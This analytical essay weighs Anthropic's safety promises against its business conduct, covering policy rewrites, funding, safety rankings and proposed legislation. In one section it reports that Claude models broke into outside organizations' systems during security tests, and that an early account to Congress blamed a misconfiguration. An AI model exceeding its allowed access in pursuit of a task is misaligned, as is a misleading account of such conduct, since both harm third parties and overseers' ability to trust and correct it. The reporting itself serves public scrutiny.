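Anthropic has also put 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's safety record, questioned what the company stood for. In response, Amodei included the fund in a list of costly things Anthropic had done for the public. Mowshowitz agreed that the items on the list had come at substantial cost.

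The gift is large enough to be credible evidence of generosity, and it reduced other stockholders' share of the company. The gift is much weaker evidence of caution. The fund holds Class N shares, so it has no general vote it could use to oppose a dangerous release. Its wealth also depends on Anthropic's share price, which gives it a financial interest in the company's growth.

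## How the cases compare with each other and with rivals' conduct

None of the nine cases is mainly about Anthropic breaking a promise that was still in force. In three cases the company rewrote a promise, and in two others outsiders inferred a promise that it had not clearly made. In the other four, labeled "conflict" in the table, Anthropic broke no promise but acted against something it had argued for or said it valued.

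| Case | What Anthropic said | What it did | How people found out | Its reason | What it gained or lost | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier releases | It did not wish to speed up AI progress; some backers recall a firmer pledge | Advertised Claude 3 as leading the field in March 2024 | Anthropic's launch and backers' recollections | It had never promised to stay behind | Gained a stronger product; lost some early supporters' trust | Inferred promise |
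| Compute | It would make every effort not to speed up AI | Committed about $895 billion | Leaks and suppliers, then the prospectus | Customers and research need the capacity | Gained room to grow; made a long pause very expensive | Conflict |
| Scaling policy | It would pause if safeguards fell behind | Dropped the promise in February 2026 | Anthropic announced it | Pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace | Gained freedom to keep developing; lost trust | Rewritten promise |
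| Gulf money | Democracies must lead in AI | Took money from Qatari and Emirati state funds from 2025 | A leaked message, then funding announcements | Staying at the frontier takes capital | Gained undisclosed sums | Conflict |
| Defense | Its weapons ban still covered government users | Narrowed the ban to autonomous weapons, then refused to go further | Anthropic announced the first exceptions; court evidence revealed later terms | Democracies should have the best AI | Gained contracts; risked billions by refusing | Rewritten promise |
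| Consumer chats | It would not train on them without explicit permission | Preset the training switch to "On" in August 2025 | Anthropic announced it | Better models and abuse detection | Gained data; lost a selling point | Rewritten promise |
| Agent products | It would be good to its users | Launched Cowork in January 2026 with a flaw it had acknowledged | Anthropic gave general warnings; outside researchers published the flaw | Limited releases improve defenses | Gained customers; exposed them to theft | Conflict |
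| Call for a slowdown | The industry should improve models more slowly | Sold shares and kept building, then delayed a training run | The prospectus; Anthropic announced the delay | One company can't slow the whole field | Raised about $94 billion; gave up at least six weeks | Conflict, since narrowed |
| Control | A trust would help it balance its goals | Let the trust elect most of the board, but founders and employees can apparently overrule it | The prospectus | Protecting the mission from short-term pressure | Kept the founders in control | Inferred promise |

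Some of these labels are debatable. The defense case would count as a conflict if a restriction on customers is not a promise to the public. Anthropic also broke some smaller promises, such as the testing rules it admitted breaking under the first RSP. Those were lapses, and it is not known to have profited from them.

### Patterns and exceptions

Eight of the nine cases include conduct that brought Anthropic money, customers, data or freedom to build. The ninth, the new control structure, mainly helped the founders. But Anthropic also did several things that cost it money. It refused the Pentagon's terms, cut off Chinese-controlled customers, and made businesses accept 30 days of data storage.

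All three decisions put sales at risk without slowing the development of new models. The same was true when Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022, because it kept using the model for research. Until late 2026, Anthropic was much more willing to give up customers than to slow development. The main exceptions came late that year, when it delayed pretraining and moved capabilities researchers to safety work.

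Several of the changes that helped the business came shortly before a launch or funding round. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and it announced the new consumer terms about a week before its $13 billion round. It dropped the pause promise the same month it raised $30 billion.

Anthropic launches models so often that much of this suspicious-looking timing could be coincidence. It made at least nine launches between February and November 2026, so about two in five days in that period fell within the two weeks before a launch. The timing matters more when a change removed a requirement that was about to apply to a product. The May 2025 security change clearly did this. The February 2026 rewrite partly did, because it removed a threshold that Anthropic's newest model might soon have crossed.

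Anthropic usually announced changes to documents it had already published, such as the RSP and its consumer terms. The public learned about its private dealings through leaks and a lawsuit. The leaks revealed Amodei's reasoning about Gulf money, the size of the compute deals and the draft bill, and the lawsuit revealed the later military terms. Most companies keep negotiations confidential, so this is not damning, but it means outsiders know least about the dealings in which money could have had the most influence.

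Anthropic is not known to have restored any of the three promises it rewrote. Within three months, it retreated from the data storage rule, a safety measure that was driving away customers. But it has also moved in the other direction, since Amodei now wants federal law to leave states free to go further than the draft bill would have allowed.

### Who chose the cases

Critics raised most of these cases, and they had no reason to collect decisions that went well. An exchange in October 2026 shows how much Anthropic's image depends on which cases are chosen. Nathan Calvin, the critic whose questions led Amodei to cite the public benefit fund, listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, and Amodei answered with nine sacrifices the company had made for safety.

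Calvin's list included the new RSP, Anthropic's in-house chip team, and the company's disclosure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei's list included support for California's SB 53, strict filters on biology questions, and the delayed release of Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reply, Amodei considered four of Calvin's items ordinary business, defended two as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. One of those three was a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration after Claude had hacked outsiders.

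Neither list can show how often Anthropic puts business ahead of safety. That would require a record of every decision in which the two conflicted, including contracts it turned down and safeguards it dropped without telling anyone. The nine cases probably omit good decisions that nobody noticed, which makes Anthropic look worse, and compromises that nobody discovered, which makes it look better. Anthropic also publishes more than most of its rivals, so critics can find more to criticize.

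### How companies revise their safety frameworks

A less selective approach is to count every change in a whole document. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) did this for the safety frameworks of seven AI companies, tracing what happened to each commitment across 12 pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the scope of a commitment, how strongly it bound the company, or what would trigger it.

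About three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In the two large Anthropic revisions Zhu traced, versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the RSP, 103 of 117 such changes (88%) did so. The share was about 67% for the other six companies combined, although OpenAI's one revision had a higher share than Anthropic's, at 30 of 32. Counting newly added commitments as improvements lowers the share to 62% for Anthropic and 40% for the other six.

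Anthropic also had more commitments to weaken. Zhu traced 73 from the first RSP and 69 from version 2.2, compared with 41 from OpenAI's first framework and no more than 49 from any other rival's. These totals are unweighted, so a minor reporting rule counts as much as the promise to pause.

Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed each change. Across all the companies that published an account, 64% of material changes were "silent" under a strict standard, which required the account to identify the change and its direction. Under a lenient standard, which required only a mention of the general type of commitment, 30% were silent. The figures for version 3.0 of the RSP were close to the average, at 67% and 31%.

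This partly supports the MisAnthropic Statement's complaint that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges. Anthropic was open about dropping the promise to pause, but did not mention, for example, removing a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu doesn't claim that any company meant to hide such changes.

Rivals were not generally more open. By the strict standard, 86% of Microsoft's changes were silent, and xAI published no account of its revisions. Anthropic was the only company to publish marked-up copies showing every edit. It did so for five revisions of the RSP but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

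The study's main weakness is that only Zhu and several Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the coding. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the strict figures are less reliable than the lenient ones. Zhu and the models agreed much more closely about which changes were material and which weakened a commitment.

### Scores for safety conduct

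The broadest recent comparison of companies' policies and practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to June 3. They graded against fixed standards, so every company could in principle have earned an A. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

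*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed only written policies. It scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic again came first, with only 34%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight commitments, including testing models and protecting their weights. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published. OpenAI satisfied 25 and Anthropic 24.

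| What the researchers scored | Date of evidence | Anthropic | Median company | Anthropic's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices overall | June 2026 | 2.66 out of 4.3 | 0.88 | 1st of 9 |
| Written safety frameworks | 2025 | 34% | 18% | 1st of 12 |
| White House commitments | End of 2024 | 80% | 50% | 2nd of 16 |

All three scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a company with good practices would score badly if it kept them secret, and a company that described its practices too generously would score well. This problem may be growing, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that frontier developers are disclosing less.

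Each comparison also has its own weaknesses. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute could weigh the indicators as they liked, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The institute collected its evidence before Anthropic called for a slowdown or went public. It campaigns on AI risk, so it is not neutral, but it has no obvious bias toward Anthropic. Max Tegmark, one of its founders, later signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

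Stelling and colleagues checked whether a policy contained a commitment, not whether the company followed it. Their study first appeared two months before Anthropic dropped its pause promise, so the 34% probably applies to an older RSP.

The White House study is almost two years out of date, and some of its points were easy to earn. Anthropic got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, though Claude produced neither. Wang and colleagues also credited Anthropic as the only company to mention a program against insider threats in its security standard. Five months after the period their evidence covers, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand skilled insiders.

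Some newer rankings test models instead of companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to get help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Such tests are harder to influence with a well-written policy than company rankings are, and this one suggests that Anthropic's spending on safeguards has had results, though it can't show whether a company has kept its commitments.

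### Better than rivals, but short of its own promises

Rivals did much the same as Anthropic in at least five of the nine cases. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and all three reversed earlier bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute. The largest American developers train on consumer chats by default, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. In 2026, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind expressed support for a possible pause, but they too made it depend on other companies stopping.

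This baseline makes it hard to argue that Anthropic is unusually reckless or greedy for an AI company, and it is what a customer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT most needs to know. But it is little help to someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise to pause, since a rival's worse behavior has no bearing on whether Anthropic would do what it said.

The charge of false branding is mainly about this second question, because Anthropic asked people to trust it on the grounds that it would act differently from its competitors. The index offers Anthropic some support, since it concluded that leaders' reassuring words at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct, and it did not include Anthropic in that criticism. But it also advised Anthropic to reverse the February change and "restore credibility of commitments".

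A company can also be safer than its rivals and keep every promise without being safe enough. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a D+, in preparing for extreme risks from future AI. One of the experts called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Safety rankings and lists of broken or rewritten promises measure different things. A company that makes no promises has none to break, but it will do badly in an index that gives credit for detailed policies. Anthropic has detailed policies, so it can score well and still fall short of them. Its safety framework earned a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. By the next edition, Anthropic had withdrawn the framework's central promise, and one expert thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade still rose to a B-, and reviewers praised the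 framework's detail and its provisions for outside review.

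## The necessary-compromise defense and how to test it

Anthropic's leaders seldom deny that the company has made compromises. They argue that it needed them to stay at the frontier, and that having a careful company there makes AI safer overall. This necessary-compromise defense runs in four steps:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. A careful company at the frontier makes the total risk lower than it would otherwise be.
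3. Staying at the frontier takes capital, customers and speed.
4. Anthropic's compromises are therefore justified.

A person could accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth. Anthropic might have managed without a particular compromise, or the harm from it might have outweighed the benefit of the company's influence. For example, fixing the flaw in Cowork before launch would hardly have put Anthropic out of the race, and neither would leaving the switch for training on consumer chats unset. Anthropic therefore has to make the argument separately for each compromise.

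### How the race to the top should work

The second step depends on the race to the top. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he wrote, other companies "almost without fail" become "much more interested" in it. He said customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

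Imitation can also work without this pressure. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other developers can adopt cheaply, and detailed risk analyses that should help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei stressed that the theory does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Hiring is a plausible way to put pressure on rivals, because few people can do frontier research and they can choose among employers. But Amodei's evidence is his own recollection. He named no company that had adopted a practice after losing a candidate, and a company can be interested in a safeguard without adopting it. Candidates also have to believe Anthropic is different, so each promise it drops weakens the pressure on rivals. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies.

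Customers can push a company toward safety or away from it. A bank may prefer the supplier whose agent is hardest to hijack, but business customers disliked Anthropic's 30-day data storage rule so much that the company retreated. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei has said rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it.

### Whether one more competitor makes things worse

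Karpf rejects the first step. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop where the money is and regulation can change where the money goes. Amodei partly agrees, since he is asking for a law to slow AI down, which would be pointless if nobody could affect its pace.

The claim is convincing if it means only that OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies would keep building without Anthropic. It is less convincing about timing. The defense holds only if those companies would have reached the same point about as soon without Anthropic, and they might have taken longer.

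A strong competitor gives every other company a reason to spend more and release sooner. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, so the dispute is about whether Anthropic's good influence outweighs that effect. The answer could easily change, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, the company's research and example cut it by 3 percentage points, and each year of lost preparation adds 6 points. If competition from Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward by six months, the two effects cancel out. If it brings dangerous AI forward by a year, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 23%.

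Amodei's own views make this objection hard to dismiss. If an extra year or two of preparation could reduce the risk as much as he thinks, losing a year to competition must also be very harmful.

Supporters answer that when people who worry about AI stay away from the frontier, the work falls to people who worry less. That is a real drawback of staying away, but it matters only if the worried people change what their companies do. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. The best evidence would be rivals' internal records of whether they raised budgets or launched products earlier in response to Claude, and those are private.

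### Whether safety work needs first place

"At the frontier" can mean leading the field or staying close behind the leader, which costs less. Amodei wrote in October that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company behind it is at the frontier. Anthropic had earlier made a stronger claim, that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted. The comment came after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary industry commitments from September 2026.

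That comment is too strong. Amodei himself wrote in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic's history supports this. It issued the first RSP in September 2023, when its best model was substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, and no other Anthropic practice is known to have spread so widely.

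A modest version of the third step is therefore sound. Anthropic needs a lot of money and a competitive model, or researchers and customers would ignore it. But it doesn't need to lead the field, or to have every available investor or contract. By mid-2026 it still had most of the money it had ever raised.

### Calvin's nine complaints and Amodei's reply

Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, had been criticizing a federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted and Politico published on October 16, 2026. On October 19 he wrote that the company's response to the backlash was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and he listed nine things that made him doubt what Anthropic stood for. Amodei replied in a post on October 21.

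Amodei gave three kinds of answer to the nine complaints:

- He called four of them ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. These were Anthropic's in-house chip team, its compute deals (which Calvin put at $500 billion), its finding that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and its heavy use of compute to speed up AI research.
- He defended two as necessary for flexibility. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop. It had also created a separate compliance framework with, in Calvin's view, nothing binding on internal use of its models.
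- He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three better: the draft bill, the remark about second place, and a letter to Congress about models that had hacked outside organizations.

The first answer is only partly convincing. Any frontier developer needs chips, but several of Anthropic's compute contracts grew between September and November. Using compute to speed up AI research is also close to what Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. The problem with the appeal to flexibility is that a company that promises to pause gives up flexibility on purpose, so that outsiders can rely on the promise. If Anthropic needed to keep its options open, it should not have made the promise so prominently.

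Amodei took responsibility for the three mistakes but apparently didn't think they showed that anything was badly wrong. In Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei believes the right number of errors for a company is more than zero. That is reasonable if the errors don't consistently favor the company, but all three of these favored Anthropic, by making its models look safer, making its lead look necessary, or making its regulation lighter.

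Before answering Calvin's complaints, Amodei had listed nine things Anthropic had done for safety that he said were very costly to it commercially:

- supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws
- strict biological safeguards
- delaying its Mythos-class models
- an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for stronger regulation
- refusing the Pentagon's terms
- supporting export controls on chips
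- refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies
- publishing long risk reports and system cards
- giving about 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agreed that they had significant downsides, but thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

The biology filters are one of the better examples. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict they are, so they annoy honest customers as well as stopping dangerous ones. They also address a threat that Anthropic has encountered. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development. Export controls are a poor example, because they mainly hold back Anthropic's Chinese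 competitors.

### The letter to Congress

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). Rep. Casar's office described the incidents in an August 10 letter with questions for the company. According to the letter, the models were told they had no internet access while Irregular, an outside company, was testing them, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three organizations.

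Calvin quoted a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". He did not date the letter, but it may have been the company's August 24 reply to these questions. On September 2, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called that reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions.

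By then Anthropic had changed its public account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This explanation is better because the misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked strangers' systems once there. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but it had little excuse for leaving the alignment problems out of its first account, since it had already described both in earlier system cards.

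### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill bears on the defense because influence over lawmakers is one of the supposed benefits of being at the frontier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the Frontier Act, a proposal introduced in July. Both would require companies to have outside evaluators assess catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's draft set no standards for these evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

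Under the bill, blocking a dangerous model would have been difficult. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case in federal court, where the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

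The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Hashim did find parts that improved on the Frontier Act, including provisions on company security and automated AI research.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said within days it would revise the bill. Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the company had copied the bill's risk threshold from California law and was open to changing it.

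Amodei gave a fuller account in an early December post, which the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and that the text would have overridden too much state law. He also said he had not read it, because the company had not intended it as a serious attempt to pass legislation. That explains the mistake but doesn't help the defense much, because Anthropic says its position lets it shape the law, and it had sent Congress a proposal that its chief executive hadn't read.

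His argument for involving the courts is better. He wrote that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because it never has to justify its decisions, while having to persuade a judge would force it to be rigorous. Mowshowitz argues that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government must be able to block a model first and argue about it later. The two positions are compatible, since a law could allow a short emergency block followed by quick court review. Mowshowitz would also prefer a formal procedure to the way the government took down Claude Fable 5 in June, without one.

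### Holding back Mythos from February to June

Amodei said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. They were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which could help both attackers and defenders. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. It did not make a model of this class generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

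The safety case for giving only defenders access is that once an AI system can find flaws that human experts have missed, defenders need time to repair them before attackers have the same tool. The restriction gave them about four months. Anthropic had also returned to something like its practice in 2022, when it held back the first Claude.

Anthropic also had several commercial reasons to wait. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork had left it short of compute, and it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone. Restricting access made it harder for competitors to train models on Mythos's answers. Describing the model as too dangerous to sell was also excellent advertising. Anthropic could still use Mythos in its own research, so the delay held back sales much more than development. Revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, though it might have risen faster with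 Mythos on sale.

Some security experts doubted that Mythos was so exceptional. Virginia Business reported that more than 50 of them signed a letter in June stating that rival models, including China's Kimi 2.7, had similar abilities. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, thought Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding flaws, but only an "incremental advance" over models that anyone could already download. If the experts were right, the delay protected people less than Anthropic suggested. But the signatories were objecting to new government curbs on the technology, which *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) described as a White House shutdown. They therefore had a reason to play down the danger.

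The delay is moderately good evidence of caution. It would be much better evidence if Anthropic published when it had enough compute to serve the model widely and when the safeguards were ready. If it had the compute in March and waited until June for the safeguards, it gave up substantial revenue for safety, but if both were ready only in June, the delay cost it little.

### How much a costly act should change anyone's mind

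Bayes' rule offers a way to compare evidence of this kind. Suppose Anthropic is either sincere and would give up a lot for safety, or treats safety mainly as marketing. For each action the company took, we multiply the odds that it is sincere by the probability that it would take that action if sincere, divided by the probability that it would take it if safety were mainly marketing. If a company would take the action in either case, that ratio is near 1 and the odds barely change.

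Here is an example that starts from even odds. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if marketing | Ratio | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises billions of dollars | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 49% |
| Then refuses a lucrative contract on principle | 40% | 10% | 4 | 79% |
| Then drops a safety promise | 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 71% |

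Critics who treat Anthropic's wealth as proof of hypocrisy are relying on very weak evidence, because a sincere company at the frontier would need to raise money as much as a cynical one would. A costly refusal, such as Anthropic's rejection of the Pentagon's terms, should be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

The result depends heavily on the second column of percentages. A company that cared only about its image might still refuse a contract to impress customers or keep its staff. If the chance of that were 25% instead of 10%, the refusal would raise the probability of sincerity only to 61%. The calculation is also misleading if it includes only favorable acts or only unfavorable ones.

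A more serious limit is that Anthropic's leaders could be completely sincere and still be wrong that their company lowers the total risk. A costly refusal gives us evidence about their motives, but hardly any about how much they speed up their rivals.

### What could count against the defense

If "necessary" means whatever keeps Anthropic at the frontier, the defense fits anything the company does. A kept promise shows good faith, a dropped one shows how strong the pressure was, and any deal that brings in money helps safety by helping Anthropic stay ahead. Anthropic's record therefore can't refute the defense or support it.

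This is a practical problem for Anthropic's employees. One early employee wrote that they would quit over a severe or willful violation of the RSP. A critic asked what could count as a violation if the company would predictably change the policy once it became too burdensome.

The rewrite of the RSP also made it harder for Anthropic to fail to meet the policy. According to Anthropic, earlier versions held its models to an acceptable level of risk whatever other developers did. The company could therefore have failed to meet them regardless of its competitors' conduct. Now most of Anthropic's duties to delay depend on what competitors are doing, which outsiders often can't see.

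Amodei offers one condition that seems to limit the defense. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what would change his mind. The condition is very hard to meet, because no number of failed methods can prove that the next one won't work. It also leaves out more likely dangers, such as safe AI being possible but taking ten years when competition allows only two.

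Some kinds of evidence could serve as a trigger:

- Models keep deceiving their developers through several generations, despite the best available training.
- Models recognize tests so reliably that good behavior in a test no longer means anything.
- Embedded evaluators conclude that they can't rule out a catastrophe, and Anthropic has no plan that would let them do so within a set time.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and Anthropic has already found that evidence about dangerous capabilities tends to be ambiguous, so it would need to choose the measurements and the deadline before it knew the results. The delay it announced in November shows that it can stop a training run for safety reasons, but it published no such criteria in advance. Without them, a promise to stop depends on what its leaders believe at the time.

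### Tests that could fail, applied to the record

A useful test must be one Anthropic could fail. Four seem fair: whether rivals copy burdensome safeguards, whether Anthropic keeps its preset limits when they become inconvenient, whether it turns down profitable opportunities, and whether it asks lawmakers in private for what it supports in public.

The record on imitation is mixed:

| What Anthropic did | What rivals did |
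|---|---|
| Published the first RSP in 2023 | Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks |
| Loosened the RSP in 2024 and dropped the pause promise in 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped pause pledges |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 | OpenAI announced its own deal within hours |
| Made businesses accept 30 days of data storage in June 2026 | OpenAI offered approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models |
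| Committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 | Companies signed a White House accord that encouraged similar steps |
| Split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts bill requiring independent evaluators | Google and OpenAI stayed on the other side |

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for the race to the top. GovAI counted the 11 followers and noted that the frameworks had become a foundation for regulation, including in California. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which is otherwise critical of the company, credits the RSP with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs. Anthropic can't claim all the credit, because governments were also asking for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. But Anthropic had shown what a framework could look like, and that a company could publish one and still compete.

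It is harder to establish whether rivals also followed Anthropic in weakening their commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself an exception if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause promise altogether. That order is consistent with imitation, but also with several companies giving way to the same pressure. GovAI worried in 2026 that others would use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If Anthropic takes credit for the spread of safety frameworks, it can't treat its influence as negligible when it loosens its own.

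Rivals have mostly copied Anthropic's documents and procedures. They did not copy the safeguards that drove customers away, and they took advantage of its data storage rule. One possible exception is misuse filters, which cost money and annoy users. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the same attempts to get dangerous help, though no public evidence shows that OpenAI built its filters because Anthropic had. Anthropic has also followed its rivals, since it was the last of six large developers to start training on consumer chats by default.

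Anthropic has a poor record of keeping limits it set in advance. It relaxed its security standard eight days before it would have applied to Claude Opus 4, and it removed its promise to pause before it had to pause. Its new rule against using a frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days will be a good test, because following it should require some sacrifice each time Anthropic trains a stronger model.

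Anthropic has a much better record of turning down money. The Pentagon refusal and the ban on Chinese-controlled customers both put large sums at risk. But until the delays of November 2026, it had seldom made a sacrifice that would slow its research, which is the kind that matters most to people who worry about an AI race.

On lawmaking, Amodei maintains that Anthropic has always asked for the same things in private as in public. He describes its approach as seeking the strongest law that can pass. In 2024 he judged that California's SB 1047 would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company was neutral, so he wrote much of a letter proposing amendments. The other companies still thought the amended bill was too strict. He says the weaker SB 53 then made it possible to push for stronger bills in five other states, and that Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's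 strongest law, in Illinois.

If that account is right, a place at the frontier did bring political influence, and a compromise led to something better. But the account comes from Amodei, and "the strongest law that can pass" is as hard to test as "necessary", since nobody knows what a harder push would have achieved. The Massachusetts bill is more independent evidence. It would make large developers hire evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other big technology companies over it.

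The draft federal bill counts against the defense, because Anthropic privately circulated terms that would have overridden state laws it had supported. Amodei has since made a commitment that outsiders can check. In his December post, he promised that Anthropic would back the five measures in his November essay: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and powers to hold back models that aren't safe enough. Federal law would mainly set a minimum for the states.

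Anthropic may get little support from the rest of the industry. Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's first essay on pacing, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic for the detailed proposals. That makes the test fairer, because the company may now lose allies by supporting a strict bill. Amodei expects the next few months to be an intense period for AI legislation. If a bill with most of the five measures comes up and Anthropic opposes it, or works to remove the waiting periods or the power to block models, it will have failed a test that its chief executive set.
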